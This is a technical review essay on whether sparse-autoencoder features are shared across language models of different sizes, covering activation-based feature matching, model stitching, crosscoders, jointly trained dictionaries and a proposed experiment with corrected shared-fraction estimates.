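Researchers have matched SAE features between small and large language models, and have trained single dictionaries that work for several models. They have found a lot of shared structure with both approaches, but have not shown whether the shared fraction changes with model size, because the matching scores cover only features the researchers have already paired, and joint training favours shared features.

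### Pairing features that activate on the same words

The usual matching method comes from Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether two models arrange their features in similar ways, even if some features differ. They paired features by their activations because directions in different models aren't directly comparable.

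1. Run the same text through both models, which must divide it into the same tokens, and record every SAE feature's activation on every token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five most strongly activating tokens, and pairs that compete for the same partner.
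4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining features into two matrices, with one row per pair, and measure how similar the matrices are.

The last step used RSA and SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation. Each row of the matrices was a feature, rather than an input as in earlier comparisons. RSA therefore tests whether two features that lie close together in one model, such as "king" and "queen", also lie close together in the other. SVCCA keeps the leading directions of variation in each matrix, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly across the two, and averages those correlations.

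*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which differ about fourfold in size. It paired features one to one by repeatedly taking the most correlated pair still available. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, and RSA peaked at 0.22. With random pairings, SVCCA was 0.005 to 0.034. Lan and colleagues had found similar values for the same two models, with an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings.

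The paired features are clearly arranged in related ways in the two models. SVCCA scores are much higher than RSA scores, probably because SVCCA can stretch and recombine directions before comparing them, as the linear maps in the galaxy study do. RSA uses the raw distances, which vary little if most feature directions are nearly at right angles.

### Similar geometry and the shared fraction

Neither score measures the convergent fraction, the share of one model's features with a match in the other. Suppose two models have dictionaries of 16,000 features each, and 2,000 features in one have true counterparts in the other. One-to-one pairing would still give all 16,000 a partner. If the filters then removed every false pair, the remaining 2,000 pairs might have an SVCCA score of 0.73. Two other models with 12,000 true counterparts could have the same score, although their convergent fraction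 would be 75% instead of 12.5%.

SVCCA scores don't track how well individual features match. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of 0.03. In the Gemma comparison, activations correlated most strongly between some early layers and between some late ones, while SVCCA scores were highest between middle layers.

The proportion of pairs that survive the filters seems closer to the fraction of features that the models share. In most of Lan and colleagues' comparisons it was 10–30%, and typically about 20%, but it depends heavily on how well the SAEs were trained. Those comparisons used public SAEs, and the ones for Pythia were trained on about 8 billion tokens. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of pairs survived, even between two SAEs for the same model, Pythia-70M.

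The filters also discard punctuation features, which the models may well share, and keep pairs with correlations as low as 0.1. The Gemma comparison by Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. With 16,384 candidates, a coincidence could easily look like a strong match. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues used up to 100 million tokens to compare neurons.

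A random pairing is also a very weak baseline. A more useful one would compare two SAEs trained on the same model. Lan and colleagues found an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between Pythia-70M SAEs trained from different random initializations, compared with 0.94 for a tiny one-layer model. Without the corresponding figure for the Gemma SAEs, it's hard to know whether 0.73 is high or low.

### Running half of one model and half of another

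A linear map between models can test whether a large model contains the information a small one uses. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps plus a constant shift between small and large models of the same family. They then ran the early layers of one model, mapped the output into the other model and ran that model's remaining layers. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

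| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT2-small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The loss in the last column was 8–17% higher than in the first. So either some features that the small model's later layers use are missing from the large model's layer, or the large model stores them in a form the linear map can't recover. Still, the combined models predicted text fairly well, which they couldn't do without a good deal of shared information.

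Chen and colleagues also used the maps to convert an SAE for a small model into one for a large model. In Gemma, the converted SAE left up to 42% of the larger model's variance unexplained, partly because the converted features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. In Pythia, starting training from the converted SAE reduced the computation needed to reach high explained variance by 30–50%.

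In the stitching results, directions that switch the language of a model's answers transferred well between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for some languages and badly for others, even with a fitted map. This casts doubt on Son and colleagues' suggestion that interpretability tools built on the smaller model could work unchanged on the larger one.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Each entry $i$ has a single activation $f_i(x)$ for an input, but a separate decoder direction in each model:

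$$\hat x^{A}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i^{A},\qquad \hat x^{B}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i^{B}$$

Training adjusts the dictionary to reconstruct both models' activations. If an entry helps reconstruct only model A's activations, its direction in model B should shrink towards zero. Comparing the lengths of an entry's two directions, called decoder norms, can therefore separate shared entries from those exclusive to one model.

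Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a crosscoder to compare two five-layer language models trained from scratch on the same text. One was an ordinary dense model. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Both used the same number of parameters per token. For each entry, Chaudhari and colleagues calculated

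$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(\frac{\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert-\lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert,\lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert\right)}+1\right)$$

The result is 0 for an entry found only in the mixture-of-experts model, 1 for one found only in the dense model, and 0.5 for one with equal norms in both. Entries between 0.3 and 0.7 were classed as shared, which means the shorter direction is at least 60% as long as the longer one.

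There were 18,940 shared features, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 exclusive to the dense model. Taken at face value, these counts give a convergent fraction of 95% for the mixture-of-experts model and 85% for the dense one, far higher than any of the fractions from matching neurons or separate SAEs.

Chaudhari and colleagues warn that the standard crosscoder objective overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ a lot. They cite many entries whose decoder vectors had similar norms in the two models but a cosine similarity near zero. I don't find this convincing by itself, because separately trained models have no common coordinates, and I would expect even a perfectly shared feature to point in unrelated directions.

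The same test makes more sense when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that 90% of the shared entries in one type of crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in another type.

### The bias towards shared features

A better reason to think that crosscoders overstate sharing is that their training objective adds up the errors for both models, so it favors entries that help both (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*). Suppose a dictionary has room for one more entry. A shared feature would reduce each model's error by 2 units, while an exclusive feature would reduce one model's error by 3. The crosscoder would learn the shared feature, because it reduces the total error by 4 rather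 than 3, but an SAE trained only on the model with the exclusive feature would learn the exclusive one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of which were exclusive to each model. The crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. In real models, standard crosscoders almost never produced an entry fully exclusive to one model. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 entries most specific to Llama had directions in Qwen that were, on average, about an eighth as long as their directions in Llama.

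This bias could make the measured shared fraction rise with model size even if the true fraction stayed the same. If larger models have more features and the dictionary stays the same size, the crosscoder has to leave more features out, and it tends to leave out the exclusive ones first.

One remedy, which Jiralerspong and Bricken credit to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is to designate some entries as shared before training. These entries have the same decoder direction in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty. They absorb much of the common activity, which leaves the other entries freer to specialise. Chaudhari and colleagues used this remedy for their final counts, so their 18,940 shared features include entries they had designated in advance. They had to set the penalty on shared entries at about 0.7 of the penalty on the others, instead of the usual 0.1 to 0.2.

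Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some dictionary entries for each model. An entry reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On the artificial data, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder or designated shared entries did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

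Applied to Llama and Qwen, the method found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with either feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that this shows only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the feature's direction, and that it may still have the concept.

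Neither remedy gives an unbiased estimate of the shared fraction. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of the entries as exclusive, so they chose the shared fraction rather than measuring it.

### One dictionary for several models

Other researchers have trained one dictionary on three or four models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* did this for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Thasarathan and colleagues found that more than 1,000 of the 6,144 entries fired about equally often in all three, though not necessarily on the same images. When an entry fired in one model, it fired in all three at the same place only 27–34% of the time on average, depending on the model.

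A separate SAE was also trained on each model, and 23–38% of the universal entries had a match there with cosine similarity above 0.5. For the unmatched entries, either joint training finds shared concepts that separate SAEs miss, or it assembles entries that aren't the best fit for any single model.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the first explanation. The researchers trained one dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared activations at points where all four had processed the same text. For about half of the training, the four models jointly determined which dictionary entries were active. For the rest, a single model determined this for all four, so that the dictionary could be used with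 each model alone.

Used this way, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of a model's variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. Most entries were used about equally by all four models. Activations of the same entry in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of features matched between separate SAEs.

Matching features between separately trained sparse autoencoders probably understates how much models share. Nothing in separate training favors the same dictionary for each model, while joint training can optimize for one that works for all of them.

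However, explained variance mostly reflects strong and common features, so a dictionary could miss thousands of rare private features and still explain nearly as much variance. When reconstructions from the shared dictionary replaced the original activations, the models' predictions shifted about 20% further from the originals than they did with separate SAEs.

The encoders could also pick out properties that can be linearly recovered from a model's activations but that the model barely uses. Ognev and colleagues can attach a new model to the finished dictionary by training only that model's encoder and decoder, keeping the entries and their descriptions fixed. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much of the fit depends on what a model has learned.

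All four models were about the same size, so the study can't show a trend with scale. The same method could test for one by training one shared dictionary on four small models and another on four large models from the same families. Comparing each dictionary with separate SAEs of the same size would show whether sharing a dictionary reduces performance more for the small models or the large ones.

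### An experiment that would measure the trend

No published study appears to have counted SAE feature matches across three or more sizes of one model family and corrected the counts for the inconsistency of SAEs. Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Researchers could use them to measure how many of a small model's features persist in larger ones. But there is only one Gemma 3 model of each size, so they couldn't use these SAEs to test whether two large models share a greater fraction of their features than two small ones do.

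That test needs at least two separately trained models at each of three or more sizes, preferably with the same architecture and training text. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, which would provide two of the sizes. The SAEs should come from the same relative depth in each model. Lim and colleagues did this when they compared three Pythia sizes, using layers halfway through each model.

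The invented figures below show why dictionary size has to vary independently of model size. They give the percentage of features shared between two models of the same size, after all corrections.

| Dictionary size | Two small models | Two large models |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16,000 | 40% | 45% |
| 64,000 | 20% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 6% | 15% |

The large models share more features than the small ones at every dictionary size. But a researcher who used 16,000 features for the small models and 256,000 for the large ones would report that the percentage of features shared fell from 40% to 15%, even though the number shared rose from 6,400 to 38,400.

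Using one dictionary size for all models doesn't settle the question either, because it may capture most of a small model's features but only the most common ones in a large model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports simulations in which SAEs with far fewer entries than true features couldn't reliably represent combinations of features. One solution is to enlarge each model's dictionary until the added features stop recurring when the SAE is retrained. The number of features that do recur is a rough estimate of how many the model has, and the fraction of shared features can be calculated from that estimate instead of from a dictionary size the researcher chose.

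The protocol of Peng and colleagues would work well for the matching. They link two features if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.7, then count matches in two ways. The first finds the largest possible one-to-one matching. The second counts only pairs in which neither feature is linked to any other. A large gap between the two counts would suggest that one dictionary has split a feature that the other keeps whole. The comparison should use millions of tokens, so that rare features fire often enough to match reliably, and it should report the matched share of each model's dictionary separately.

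The result then needs two corrections. Let $M_{AB}$ be the share of model A's features with a match in model B, $M_{AA'}$ the share with a match in a second SAE for model A, and $M_0$ the share with a match when the text is shuffled for one model. The corrected fraction is

$$\hat C(A\to B)=\frac{M_{AB}-M_0}{M_{AA'}-M_0}$$

It is 0 if the models match no better than chance, and 1 if they match as well as two SAEs for one model do. Subtracting $M_{AA'}$ from $M_{AB}$ instead would be misleading. In the earlier example, the models share 80% of their features at both sizes, yet the gap between the match and the baseline grows from 9 to 12 points.

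The mix of features may also change with model size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that features responding to a single token made up 0.47% of the dictionary in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. These are few, but if other easily matched features also become rarer, the overall fraction of matched features could fall even if each kind were still as widely shared. Reporting the corrected fraction separately for common and rare features, and for different kinds of features, would show whether this happens.

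The same design could test breadth of training. Some pairs of models would be trained on one kind of text and others on many, with model size and the amount of text held fixed. The test text should be of a kind that all the models were trained on. Otherwise the narrowly trained models' features might differ only because the test text was unlike their training data, as may have happened with the network trained only on faces.
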